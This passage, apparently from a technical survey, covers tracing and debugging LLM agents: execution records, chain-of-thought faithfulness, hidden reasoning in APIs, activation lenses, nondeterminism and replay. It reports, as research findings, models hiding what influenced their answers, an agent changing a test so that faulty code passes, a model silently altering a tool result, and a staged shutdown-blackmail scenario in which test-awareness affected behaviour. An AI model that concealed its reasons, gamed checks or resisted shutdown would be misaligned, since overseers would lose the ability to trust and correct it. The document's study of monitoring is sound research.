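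*Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) formally defines this approach and implements it for the language AgentSpeak. In it, an explanation of an action is an earlier point at which the agent could have done something else and avoided the action. Finding such points requires a trace that contains the agent's beliefs as they change, the alternative plans available at each choice, and the steps the agent carried out within each plan.

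In Winikoff's example, an agent that delivers coloured blocks in a set order tries to pick up a blue block, b2, and fails because it is already holding another block. When the programmer asks why it tried, the software reports that the agent believed b2 was blue, that blue was the next colour needed and that it was not holding b2. All three beliefs were true. The programmer asks about the last one and learns that it had been true since the run began. This leads the programmer to the mistake in the rule, which checked whether the agent was holding b2 instead of whether it was holding any block.

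A list of actions would have shown the failed attempt but not the condition that made the agent try. Winikoff cites evidence that this style of debugging can save time. The Whyline, an earlier tool that answered similar questions about ordinary programs, cut debugging time by a factor of eight in a test with programmers using Alice, a language for beginners. That result may not hold for agents.

A language-model agent has no equivalent list of beliefs. Its context contains the information available to it, its instructions describe its goals, and its tool descriptions list some of its options. But these don't determine its choice the way AgentSpeak's rules do, so a "why?" question may have no definite answer in the trace.

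### The Agent Execution Record

One response is to have the agent write down its reasons as it works. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a standard format for this, the Agent Execution Record (AER). At each step, the agent fills in three fields alongside its tool calls: its reason for the action (intent), its interpretation of the result (observation), and how that interpretation affects what it will do next (inference).

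In their main example, an agent investigates why users can't connect to a database. Its second step checks the listeners, the programs that accept connections on each of the database's three machines. In shortened form, the record looks like this:

```
intent        Find the machine whose listener is failing
tool result   1: OK   2: OK   3: no listener
observation   The listener on machine 3 is down, which explains the failures
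inference     This is the immediate cause; make a new plan to find the root cause
```

The AER also includes much of the evidence described earlier. An opening section records what triggered the run, which versions of the agent, model and prompt it used, and which retrieved documents entered the context. This section also records the chain of authority. In the example, the chain runs from an automatic alert to the on-call team and then to the agent, which has permission to read monitoring data for the payments service. Every plan has a version number, and a revised plan points to the step that prompted it. The final verdict includes a confidence score, the steps that support it and the explanations the agent rejected.

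The format is mainly for comparing many runs. A company could ask how often its agent changes plan after the first step, or whether human experts disagree more often with verdicts with confidence below 0.7. Free text might contain the same information, but the company would have to extract it from thousands of differently worded replies.

Vispute and Kadam also argue that nobody can, in general, reconstruct these fields reliably from an agent's saved state, which includes its message history and tool calls. They imagine two runs in which the agent checks the listeners at the second step. In one, it is following a plan to test each part of the system in turn. In the other, it has noticed an error code that suggests a listener problem. They say the saved state is identical in both runs, although the agent's intent is different.

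This example conflicts with their definitions. The saved state includes the message history, and they assume investigators can read the full text of every model reply. If the agent wrote its reason in either run, the two histories would differ. If it wrote no reason in either, the model would have received the same text both times, and different entries in the intent field might reflect only random variation in its replies.

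The argument does support a weaker claim, which Vispute and Kadam also make. An agent might not mention its reason unless the format requires one, and a consistent field is easier to search than free text. But the agent writes that field itself, and Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that it may invent a plausible explanation or fill the field with empty phrases. A standard format can't show whether a model's stated reason is the real one.

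For the refund, the intent field at step 3 might read "Refund the order total of $7,315." This would suggest that the agent took 7315 to be the order total and wasn't obeying a customer's demand for that sum. But the agent could write the same sentence under any of the three possible causes of the refund, so the shop would still need the tool result and the context to identify the cause.

Vispute and Kadam propose an independent check on the actions in an agent's record. One program intercepts the messages between the agent and its tools, another logs its shell commands, and a third watches for changes to files. The agent can read these logs but can't edit them. After the run, another program compares them with the agent's record, looking for missing or invented actions, wrong tool names and wrong inputs, and produces a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The comparison can catch an agent that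 reports searching the Montreal region when its request specified Ashburn, an error they describe from their own deployment.

The refund agent could receive a perfect score by accurately reporting that it requested $7,315. The score measures whether the agent described its actions correctly, not whether those actions were right. It also can't be used to verify the agent's stated reasons.

The database example contains a mistake of this kind. In the first step, the agent looks up the database's network name and receives three addresses. It writes in its observation field that all three are responding, and in its verdict it cites this step to rule out a network fault because "all nodes" were reachable. But looking up a name doesn't contact the machines at those addresses, so the result supports neither claim. The intercepted tool call would match the agent's record, so the fidelity score would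 not fall. A reader can notice the error only because the record includes both the tool's result and the agent's interpretation.

The AER was still largely untested when Vispute and Kadam described it in March 2026. Their preliminary estimate was that a simplified ten-step investigation would take 25 to 130 kilobytes to store as an AER, and about 560 as full snapshots of the agent's state at every step. The saving might be much smaller compared with a log that stores each message only once. Their planned tests include replaying 50 incidents with a different prompt and asking experts to rate the stated intent at 50 randomly chosen steps. The experts could judge whether an intent made sense given the evidence, but not whether it actually led the model to act.

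## Stated reasoning and internal activations as evidence

If the refund agent wrote "The order total is $7,315" just before it requested the payment, that sentence may or may not give the real reason for the mistake. The value of such an explanation as evidence depends partly on when the model wrote it.

Reasoning written before an action can affect that action. A model generates each token based on the text so far, so a sentence about the order total can influence the refund request that follows. But the model might have requested $7,315 no matter what it had written first.

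After an agent makes a payment, an engineer can send the conversation back to the model and ask why the agent paid that amount. The explanation comes from a separate, later model call, so it can't have influenced the payment. The model processes the earlier conversation again, so its answer may reflect some of what shaped the original choice, but it may also be a guess based on the same evidence the engineer has.

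Activations are the numbers a model computes as it produces its output. Every choice the model makes depends on them, whether or not its text mentions the reason. But activations aren't in words, so researchers need a method for interpreting them, and the interpretation can be wrong or incomplete.

### Testing stated reasoning

Stated reasoning is faithful to the extent that it mentions the factors that actually influenced the model. Nobody has a full list of those factors, so researchers add one of their own. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with a cue that points to a particular option, such as a remark that an expert favours B. If the model switches to B, the cue probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it:

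faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue / all switched answers

Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in 2023 and found that models changed their answers but did not mention the cue in their explanations. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried six types of cue on models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

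Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including several from late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a cue and again with each of the six cues, for a total of 41,832 runs. The cues changed 10,276 answers. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A team therefore can't assume that one model's rate applies to another.

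These rates are less precise than they look. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Some answers may also have switched by chance rather than because of the cue, and the test would count those as unfaithful.

A log that contains only final answers would lose most of the acknowledgements of the cue. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is short and covers only what the user asked.

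A low faithfulness rate doesn't mean that most reasoning is false. *Observability, Debugging & Robustness* describes a test without planted cues, in which researchers asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" GPT-4o-mini argued for "yes" to both in 13% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04% when it reasoned first, although it had left out three quarters of the influential cues in the cue test. The cue test counts only cases in which a planted cue changed the answer, while the paired questions detect only influences strong enough to produce a contradiction.

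Models may also fail to disclose an influence that appears in their own reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning, such as a decision to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The inserted reasons affected the output, but the models didn't disclose them. Asking the refund agent why it paid $7,315 would therefore be a poor way to check any explanation it had already given.

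### What unfaithful reasoning can still show

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful for monitoring, as Baker and colleagues argue in work that Young summarises. Monitoring requires only text that tends to differ between good and bad runs, not a complete account of the model's computation. If a coding agent writes that it will change a test so that its faulty code passes, its operators have good reason to intervene, even if the text omits everything else that led to the decision.

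According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that reading its models' reasoning helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour. Several of those researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described the method as valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

A model's statements are usually better evidence than its omissions. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an even chance that a customer's note influenced a refund, and the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the note. If the model acknowledges 39.7% of real influences and never cites a note that had no influence, the chance that the note mattered falls only to 38%. If it acknowledges 89.9%, the chance falls to 9%. Both acknowledgment rates are Young's and come from exam questions, so the shop would have to measure its own agent.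 It could add a note in test runs and, where the note changes the refund, count how often the reasoning mentions it.

For debugging, stated reasoning is most useful as a source of claims to check. If an agent writes "The order total is $7,315", an engineer can compare that figure with the tool result and the context. If both contain "total: 40", the model misread or ignored the right figure. If the agent had instead written "The price is missing, so I will use the other number", the engineer would look for a step where the harness dropped the price. Engineers can also search the reasoning from many failed runs for similar claims and investigate those runs together.

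Something the agent doesn't mention in its stated reasoning may still have caused a failure, and a convincing reason doesn't prove that the step containing it was the cause. Stated reasoning also can't show that a repair works. After a change to its instructions, the agent might write "I must refund only the order total" and still request the wrong amount, so the shop has to check the amounts.

### What developers receive

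Young could read the models' full reasoning, but developers who use commercial models usually can't. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the current documentation for its Claude models, the API (the interface through which programs call the models) returns reasoning in separate blocks, each with a text field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Depending on a setting, the text field contains a summary or is empty, and no setting returns the original text. On newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the field is empty by default.

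The developer McCanna looked through the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found a 600-character signature but no reasoning text. McCanna warns other developers to consider this before they promise anyone an audit trail.

OpenAI has a similar policy. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written for o3 and o4-mini, explains that users see only a summary of the reasoning. The API can also return an encrypted version of the reasoning for use in later calls. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff acknowledges that o3 sometimes omits even the summary, particularly when a request includes tools, as an agent's requests normally do. The reply also describes improvements for newer models.

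Developers can get the full reasoning text from some open-weight models. A user in another forum thread, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss provides it. A team that needs complete reasoning in its traces may therefore have to choose a model that provides it.

Summarizing the reasoning is another step that can lose information. Anthropic uses a separate model to write its summaries. If the refund agent had reasoned that "7315 might be the order number, but I'll treat it as the total", a short summary might contain only "Refunding the order total." An engineer couldn't tell whether the agent had failed to notice the ambiguity or the summary had left it out. Because summaries can omit such details, faithfulness rates measured on full reasoning don't apply directly to them.

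Even a block with text may not contain reasoning. Several Claude models also write progress updates, short notes for the person watching the agent, between tool calls. A developer can't distinguish these notes from summarised reasoning when summaries are turned on. If the text is omitted, both kinds of block are empty, so an empty block doesn't prove that the model reasoned about the action. The model may also skip reasoning for a request it treats as simple and return no block.

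Developers might try to avoid these limits by asking the agent to include its reasoning in its ordinary reply, but Anthropic warns that some models may refuse requests that attempt to extract their internal reasoning. A short intent field, like the one in the Agent Execution Record, requires the agent to disclose less, but a team would still need to check that the field's wording doesn't cause refusals.

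The encrypted copy lets a model continue from its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the API now returns an error if a developer sends back a reasoning block after changing the instructions, tools or messages that preceded it. The same rule applies to several other recent models for accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic introduced the rule to make it harder for others to extract Claude's reasoning and train competing models on it.

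The rule also affects engineers who want to rerun part of a trace. If the shop reworded its refund tool and restarted the agent at step 3, the reasoning from step 1 would no longer match the tools. The shop could tell the API to drop that reasoning, but the new run would then differ from the original in both the tool's wording and the missing reasoning. On some models, a reasoning block works only in the account that created it or a linked one. If an outside investigator used a separate account, the API would drop the earlier reasoning and still reply, without returning an error.

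A trace should therefore include the encrypted blocks exactly as they arrived, the display setting, and a label showing whether any readable text is full reasoning, a summary or possibly a progress update. Otherwise, someone who reads the trace months later may wrongly conclude from a blank field that the model didn't think about the refund.

### Reconstructing reasoning that an agent did not write

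Some agents use models that answer without writing any reasoning first. Asking such a model to think step by step changes its input and may change its action. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that reconstructs the agent's possible reasoning after it has acted, without altering the agent.

Watson gives the agent's input and output to a surrogate, a second agent with the same model and settings. The surrogate writes reasoning that could connect the two. Models trained to fill gaps in text can write this reasoning directly. With other models, Watson asks the surrogate to reason from the original input and discards any attempt that reaches a different output.

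Watson checks the reconstruction by hiding one part of the input at a time, such as a sentence, and running the original agent again. It measures how much each omission changes the probabilities of the output tokens. A judge model then rejects any reconstruction that gives too little weight to the most influential parts or too much to the least influential. In the experiments, Watson collected at least ten acceptable reconstructions for each case, and another model summarised what they had in common.

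Rombaut and colleagues had a developer use these summaries on two failed attempts to locate bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. In one case, the reconstructed reasoning focused on an example folder and left out a function that was named in the bug report. The developer told the agent to look at that function, and the agent found the right file. Because the function was already in the bug report, this case doesn't show how much the reconstruction contributed.

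The larger tests found little benefit. A model reviewed an agent's first attempt and wrote a hint for its second, either with or without Watson's reconstruction. The coding agent AutoCodeRover located the bug in 75 of 103 tasks with the reconstruction and 71 without it. OpenHands, another coding agent, did so in 34 of 57 tasks with it and 33 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

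Rombaut and colleagues also compared the reconstructions with reasoning that a model had written itself. Qwen3-8B answered 374 questions once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, and gave the same answer both times in 307 cases. A judge model considered the reconstruction equivalent to the model's own reasoning in 212 of those, or 69%. Rombaut and colleagues suggest that some mismatches may arise because Watson's version is closer to the real process. The experiment can't settle this, since it had no independent record of the real process, and the two answers came from separate runs and may have had different causes.

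Another limit is that the surrogate already has the output, so in the refund case it will tend to generate reasoning that justifies $7,315. Hiding parts of the input would help if the number appeared only once, but it appears in both the customer's message and the order record. Hiding one leaves the other, so both might seem unimportant. Rombaut and colleagues describe the result as a representative sample of possible reasoning rather than a complete account. Each investigation also requires ten or more reconstructions, plus one rerun for every part of the input.

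### Reading activations

Activations are the remaining evidence when an agent's context and stated reasoning don't explain its choice. They could become more important if future models write less of their reasoning down. Looped Transformers are networks that pass data through the same layers several times. Fortune (2026) reports that several AI safety experts fear other companies will extend this technique until humans can't follow their models' reasoning at all.

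Each of a language model's many layers updates a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a particular kind of information in these vectors. The shop could train one to distinguish order numbers from amounts, using vectors from thousands of test runs in which it knew which was which, and then apply it to the vectors for 7315 at step 3. Young cites research in which probes detected information about an answer's correctness that was missing from the model's stated reasoning. However, a successful probe shows only that the information was present, and the model may not have used it.

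An attribution graph is meant to show which information the model used to produce one output. Its nodes include patterns of activity that researchers have linked to concepts, and its connections estimate how strongly each node affected the others and the output. Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and, according to *J-Space* (2026), traced several steps of hidden reasoning and the planning of rhymes in poetry. A graph of the refund request might show whether the amount came mainly from the customer's message or from the order record. Because the connections are estimates, researchers still need to test them by changing a pattern and checking whether the output changes.

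Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for activity that a model could put into words but may not have written. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in one layer would affect the final layer, which determines the model's next word:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector for token t at layer ℓ, and t′ is the same token or a later one. Averaging over many positions in 1,000 sample texts gives one matrix for each layer. Multiplying an activation by the matrix for its layer, and then applying the model's usual conversion from final vectors to words, produces a ranked list of words. The top words are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

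Gurnee and colleagues also changed the activations to test whether these words affect Claude's answers. When Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, so the "spider" pattern had helped to produce the original answer.

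The lens has also been useful in auditing agents, but its output needs interpretation. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's incorrect result with the right value and didn't disclose the change. The lens listed "secret" immediately after the incorrect result arrived. It had listed "hiding" before the model saw the result, which Gurnee and colleagues attribute to instructions that described tool calls as private. An investigator who saw only "hiding" could easily have mistaken it for evidence of a plan to deceive.

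Another experiment placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and its stated reasoning described the situation as a test in 71% of them. When Gurnee and colleagues removed internal activation patterns linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional", that share fell to 3% and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test had therefore contributed to its good behaviour, although it still did not attempt blackmail in most runs without those patterns.

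The lens can't fully account for a model's reasons. Its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it has no entry for a phrase such as "order number". Its readings are also mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. More importantly, a model can use information that doesn't pass through the patterns the lens identifies. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in those patterns, Claude named French as the language of a Spanish passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. If copying a number into a refund request is similarly automatic, the lens might show nothing unusual when the model copies the wrong one.

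### Storing activations

Complete activations take up far more space than text. In a hypothetical model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte numbers per token in each layer, the activations for one token would take up about 1.3 megabytes, compared with about four bytes for its text. The table assumes a refund run of 4,000 tokens and a harness that only adds to the context, so each token needs to be stored only once.

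| What the trace contains | One run | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 16 kilobytes | 160 megabytes |
| Top ten lens words in 25 layers, for the 50 tokens of the refund request | 50 kilobytes | 500 megabytes |
| Activations from one layer | 66 megabytes | 655 gigabytes |
| Activations from all layers | 5.2 gigabytes | 52 terabytes |

Storing only the lens words is practical, but investigators can later examine only what the lens can detect at the chosen points. A provider could also run a probe during each call and store only its score, if it knew in advance what to look for.

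A team with the model's weights doesn't need to store activations, because running the same model on the same tokens reproduces them, apart from small numerical differences. It could store 16 kilobytes per run and compute activations only for the runs that fail. It would need to save the model version and every token, including the full reasoning, because a summary would produce different activations.

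Only the provider of a commercial model has access to both the network and the full reasoning. Anthropic's API returns text, tool calls and encrypted reasoning, but no activations. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens for research and audits, including an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has published code for applying the lens to other models. There appears to be no public account of a provider storing activations for its customers' deployed agents.

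## Debuggability: reproducing a failure and testing a repair

An explanation of the $7,315 refund is a hypothesis until someone tests it, whether it came from the trace, the agent's stated reasoning or its activations. The usual test in software is to reproduce the failure, change the suspected cause and check that the failure disappears. Resending the customer's message isn't enough, because an agent's output varies from run to run.

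### Why a second run differs

Sampling is the most familiar reason that the same input can produce different outputs. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output.

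Models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

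The differences come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The programs that do the arithmetic on its graphics processors (GPUs) divide long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that may be enough to change which one the program picks. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the model's computation normally gives identical results when the whole batch is the same, which counts against the common explanation that the differences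 arise because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

One different token can change everything the model writes after it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) processed 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most pairs shared almost no further stretch of text. In an agent's run, that first difference might be a digit in a refund amount or the name of a tool.

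Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU programs so that they add numbers in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The repeatable version took 42 seconds on a test workload that normally took 26. SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for running models, have since adopted the approach, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang did so.

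The slowdown can be much larger on a shared server. Gond and colleagues measured a server handling 11 requests at once. When one request needed a repeatable answer, the server's total output fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, and discards any that differ. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so that the ordinary fast programs always add numbers in the same order. It produced 15% to 324% more output than the rewritten programs.

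CoRun's guarantee holds only while the hardware, the software and the division of the model among GPUs stay the same. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that changing the number or version of GPUs can noticeably change a model's responses, especially when it reasons at length. Customers who buy access to a commercial model can't install any of these fixes themselves.

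A provider may also replace a model but keep its name. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the model name "deepseek-v4-flash" and a temperature of zero in every experiment, but had no confirmation of which version they were using. They therefore do not claim that either setting made their results reproducible.

Data from outside the agent can change too. In one of their runs, Wikipedia answered a request normally but later refused the same request with a "too many requests" error. The refund run also changed the data that a second run would read. The order record may now show a completed refund, in which case the agent would probably tell the customer that the money was on its way.

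Differences in timing can have similar effects. A slow tool may time out in one run but not in another, so only the first run contains a retry. Two parallel tool calls may finish in a different order, which changes the order of their results in the context. If the harness writes the current time into the system prompt, the context will differ in every run, and even a deterministic model may reply differently.

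### The chance of seeing a failure again

Suppose an agent makes 50 model calls, and each has a 99% chance of repeating its earlier reply when it receives the same context. The chance that all 50 replies repeat is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

About 39% of reruns would therefore diverge from the original, even if every tool returned the same results. For a 95% chance of repeating the whole run, each call would have to repeat about 99.9% of the time.

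A rerun can depart from the original and still fail in the same way, for instance if the model words its reply differently but requests the same wrong amount. Engineers who only want to see the failure again need to know how often it occurs. If it occurs in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n reruns is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

This reaches 95% only at 149 reruns.

Testing a repair this way takes as many runs. If a change had no effect, 149 runs without a failure would happen only 5% of the time, so a clean result would be fairly good evidence that the change had helped. It would not show that the problem was gone, because a change that only halved the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, would still have a 22% chance of producing 149 clean runs.

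### How replay works

Replay removes the variation from the part of a run that comes before the point of interest. Luan and colleagues built a system called SymTrace that does this for groups of cooperating agents. It works as follows:

1. During the original run, SymTrace saves the request and result of every model call and tool call, in order. It also saves the task, the initial state and the configuration.
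2. To begin a replay, it restarts the agents' own software from that initial state.
3. Whenever the software makes a model or tool call, SymTrace intercepts the request and compares its position and content with the next entry in the record. If they don't match, the replay stops.
4. If they match, SymTrace returns the recorded result, and the software continues as if it had just received a live one.
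5. At a point chosen by the engineer, SymTrace stops using the record. It adds a new instruction to the next model request, and from then on every model and tool call is live.

The change at the fifth stage is an intervention, a deliberate change to one step of a run, after which the rest runs again. If the shop wanted to know whether a clearer instruction would have prevented the wrong refund, it could intervene at step 3:

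| Step | Source of the result | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model call | Record | The harness receives the original request to look up order 7315 |
| 2. Tool call | Record | The harness receives the original order record |
| 3. Model call | Live | The model receives the original context plus the new instruction |
| 4. Tool call | Live, in a test copy of the payment service | The service receives whatever amount the model now requests |
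| 5. Model call | Live | The model writes to the customer about the new result |

The new instruction must not appear before step 3. If the engineers put it in the system prompt from the start, the context at step 1 would no longer match the record and the replay would stop there. The test therefore shows how the model responds to the instruction after taking its first step without it. The shop would still need to try some complete runs with the new prompt before using it with customers.

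Replay makes a rare failure easier to reproduce only if the recorded context contains whatever makes the failure likely. Suppose the harness drops the price in 2.5% of runs, and the model then requests the wrong amount 80% of the time. The failure occurs in 2% of all runs, but engineers who start from a recorded context without the price have a 96% chance of seeing it within two attempts. If the model instead confuses the two numbers in 2% of runs for no visible reason, each attempt from step 3 still has a 2% chance of failing, and engineers need the same 149 attempts. This difference in failure rates on replay is a clue to the cause, which is why some diagnostic methods resample individual steps to measure their effect.

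### Conditions for a valid replay

Luan and colleagues state four conditions under which a replay faithfully reconstructs the earlier part of a run. The task, initial state, code and configuration must be the same as in the original run. Between boundaries, the software must be deterministic, so that the same state and result always lead to the same next request. The record must contain everything that affected the run, including outside input and the order of parallel operations. The replay must check every request before it returns a recorded result. The model and the tools don't have to be repeatable, because the replay doesn't call them until it goes live.

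An unrecorded clock is enough to violate these conditions. If the harness writes the time into the context but the recorder doesn't treat the clock as a boundary, the first request in the replay will contain a new time and won't match the recorded one. The replay should stop there, because continuing would give the agent responses recorded for different requests.

Replaying a recorded result also doesn't repeat the action that produced it. Suppose an agent opens a support ticket at step 2 and updates it at step 6. During a replay, the agent receives the recorded message that ticket 812 exists, but the test system contains no such ticket. If the replay switches to live execution at step 5, the update will fail for a reason unrelated to the original run. The engineers could avoid this by restoring a saved copy of the ticket system, or by resetting it and opening the ticket again with a live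 call. Live steps need a test environment in any case, or an experiment on the refund agent might pay out another $7,315.

### Repeating the output, the failure or the cause

Replay is much older than AI agents, and its developers have long disagreed about how much of a run it needs to reproduce. Recording every detail slows a program down, so some tools record very little and later construct a run that fits the recorded data. Such a run may be useless for debugging, as Zamfir, Altekar and colleagues argued in *Debug Determinism* (2011).

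In one of their examples, a bug makes a program add 2 and 2 and print 5. A tool that guarantees only that the output will be the same might construct a run with inputs 1 and 4. The program again prints 5, but this time the answer is right, so the developer has no failure to study.

Reproducing the failure may not be enough either. In another example, a server loses messages because two operations interfere in its memory. A tool that guarantees only to reproduce the same failure might construct a run in which a congested network loses the messages instead. The developer can't do anything about the network and may wrongly conclude that the program is fine.

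Zamfir and colleagues propose debug determinism, which requires a replay to reproduce both the original failure and its root cause. A repair makes the program meet some condition, such as checking that an input fits into the memory set aside for it, and they define the root cause as the absence of that condition. Their measure of debugging fidelity is 1 if a replay reproduces the failure and its root cause, 1/n if it reproduces the failure through a different cause, where n is the number of possible causes, and 0 if it doesn't reproduce the failure.

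Suppose the harness dropped the price in the original refund run. In a rerun, the model receives the price but confuses the two numbers and again requests $7,315. The failure has three possible causes, so the rerun's fidelity is 1/3. Engineers who studied only the rerun would probably reword the instructions and leave the harness unchanged. If they instead replayed steps 1 and 2 from the record, a deterministic harness would drop the price again, so the original cause would be present when the model made its choice.

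A recorder can preserve the cause of a failure without recording everything. Zamfir and colleagues examined a bug in Hypertable, a distributed database, that lost several thousand rows without reporting an error when several programs loaded data at once. The cause lay in the small part of the code that manages where data goes, so a recorder that covered only this part in detail would have captured it with modest overhead. But this was a single bug that its developers had already solved, and nobody knows in advance which part of a program will contain the next one. SymTrace carries a similar risk because it records what crosses an agent's boundaries and leaves out the rest of the software's memory.

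### Repairs and lucky reruns

Luan and colleagues used SymTrace to find out how often agent failures recur and whether common repair methods work. They gave 200 web tasks, such as finding information or changing a record on a site, to three multi-agent systems: AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. Three people independently marked the earliest step in each failed run at which someone could have corrected the error, and a fourth reviewed their work and made the final choice.

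The researchers then tried to reproduce each failure three times by rerunning the whole task and three times by replaying the run up to the marked step and continuing live. They counted a failure as reproduced only if a language model judged that the new failure had the same type and specific mechanism as the original. Reproducing the mechanism comes closer to reproducing the cause than failing the task again does, although the mechanism visible in a trace may itself be a symptom of a deeper cause.

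| Method | Attempts that reproduced the failure | Failures reproduced in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rerun | 67.97% | 41.42% |
| Replay, then live from the marked step | 80.78% | 52.43% |

The replays did not reproduce every failure, even though all 6,159 reused steps matched the originals. The model ran the marked step live, so it had to make the faulty decision again. In one case, three replays with identical beginnings ended in three different unsupported answers. Reusing the recorded decision would have reproduced every failure, but only by copying the mistake instead of having the model make it again.

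In 71% of cases, the marked step came so early that SymTrace reused only two or three steps. In these cases, replay beat a complete rerun by about 10 percentage points. The advantage was about 26 points when SymTrace reused at least nine steps. Changes in outside data, such as Wikipedia's refusal, account for some of the remaining failures to reproduce, and the experiment included runs whose outside state had not been restored.

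The judge's errors probably lowered the figures slightly. When the researchers checked 72 of its decisions, they found five clear mistakes, all rejections of genuine reproductions. They estimate that the judge was wrong, or possibly wrong, in at most about 7% of all cases.

In the repair experiment, Luan and colleagues compared three methods that restart the whole task with three that intervene once in a replay. The restart methods had up to three attempts, and a repair counted as successful if any attempt passed the benchmark's own check.

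| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired, out of 536 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart without guidance | 3 | 37 | 6.90% |
| Restart and ask the agents to reflect on their failed answer | 3 | 23 | 4.29% |
| Restart with advice to check the failed answer critically | 3 | 20 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at the last step, with general advice | 1 | 7 | 1.31% |
| Intervene at a random step, with general advice | 1 | 20 | 3.73% |
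| Intervene at a suspicious step, with specific advice | 1 | 108 | 20.15% |

The most successful method, SymTrace, looks for four symptoms as a run proceeds: a broken task requirement, repeated or stalled work, an unresolved error, and a mismatch between the agent's plan, action and result. Fixed rules pick out candidate steps, and a language model confirms or rejects them. SymTrace then replays the run up to the first step with a high enough score and gives the agent the symptoms and evidence it found, but not the right answer.

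The result is good evidence that a trace can guide repairs, since the methods that restarted the task had access to at most the failed answer, not the steps that led to it. It's less clear whether the method did better because of the step it chose or the advice it gave, since the random and last-step interventions differed from it in both. The researchers didn't test an intervention at the suspicious step with only general advice, which would have separated the two effects. All the experiments used one model, and even the best method left four out of five failures unrepaired.

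Asking agents to reflect or criticise themselves worked no better than trying again. A plain restart can also pass without fixing the cause of the failure. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the pages they retrieved didn't contain the data. With both methods that gave them feedback, the agents reported that they couldn't determine the answer. After a plain restart, they answered 30%, which was correct, but admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns. The benchmark counted this as a repair, although the agents still had no data.

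Successful runs were no more stable than failed ones. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 of them three times each, with the same settings and a temperature of zero. Of the 162 attempts, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. A developer who had changed a prompt before the repeats might have blamed the change for these failures, just as they might have credited it when a failed task succeeded.

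### What counts as a faithful replay

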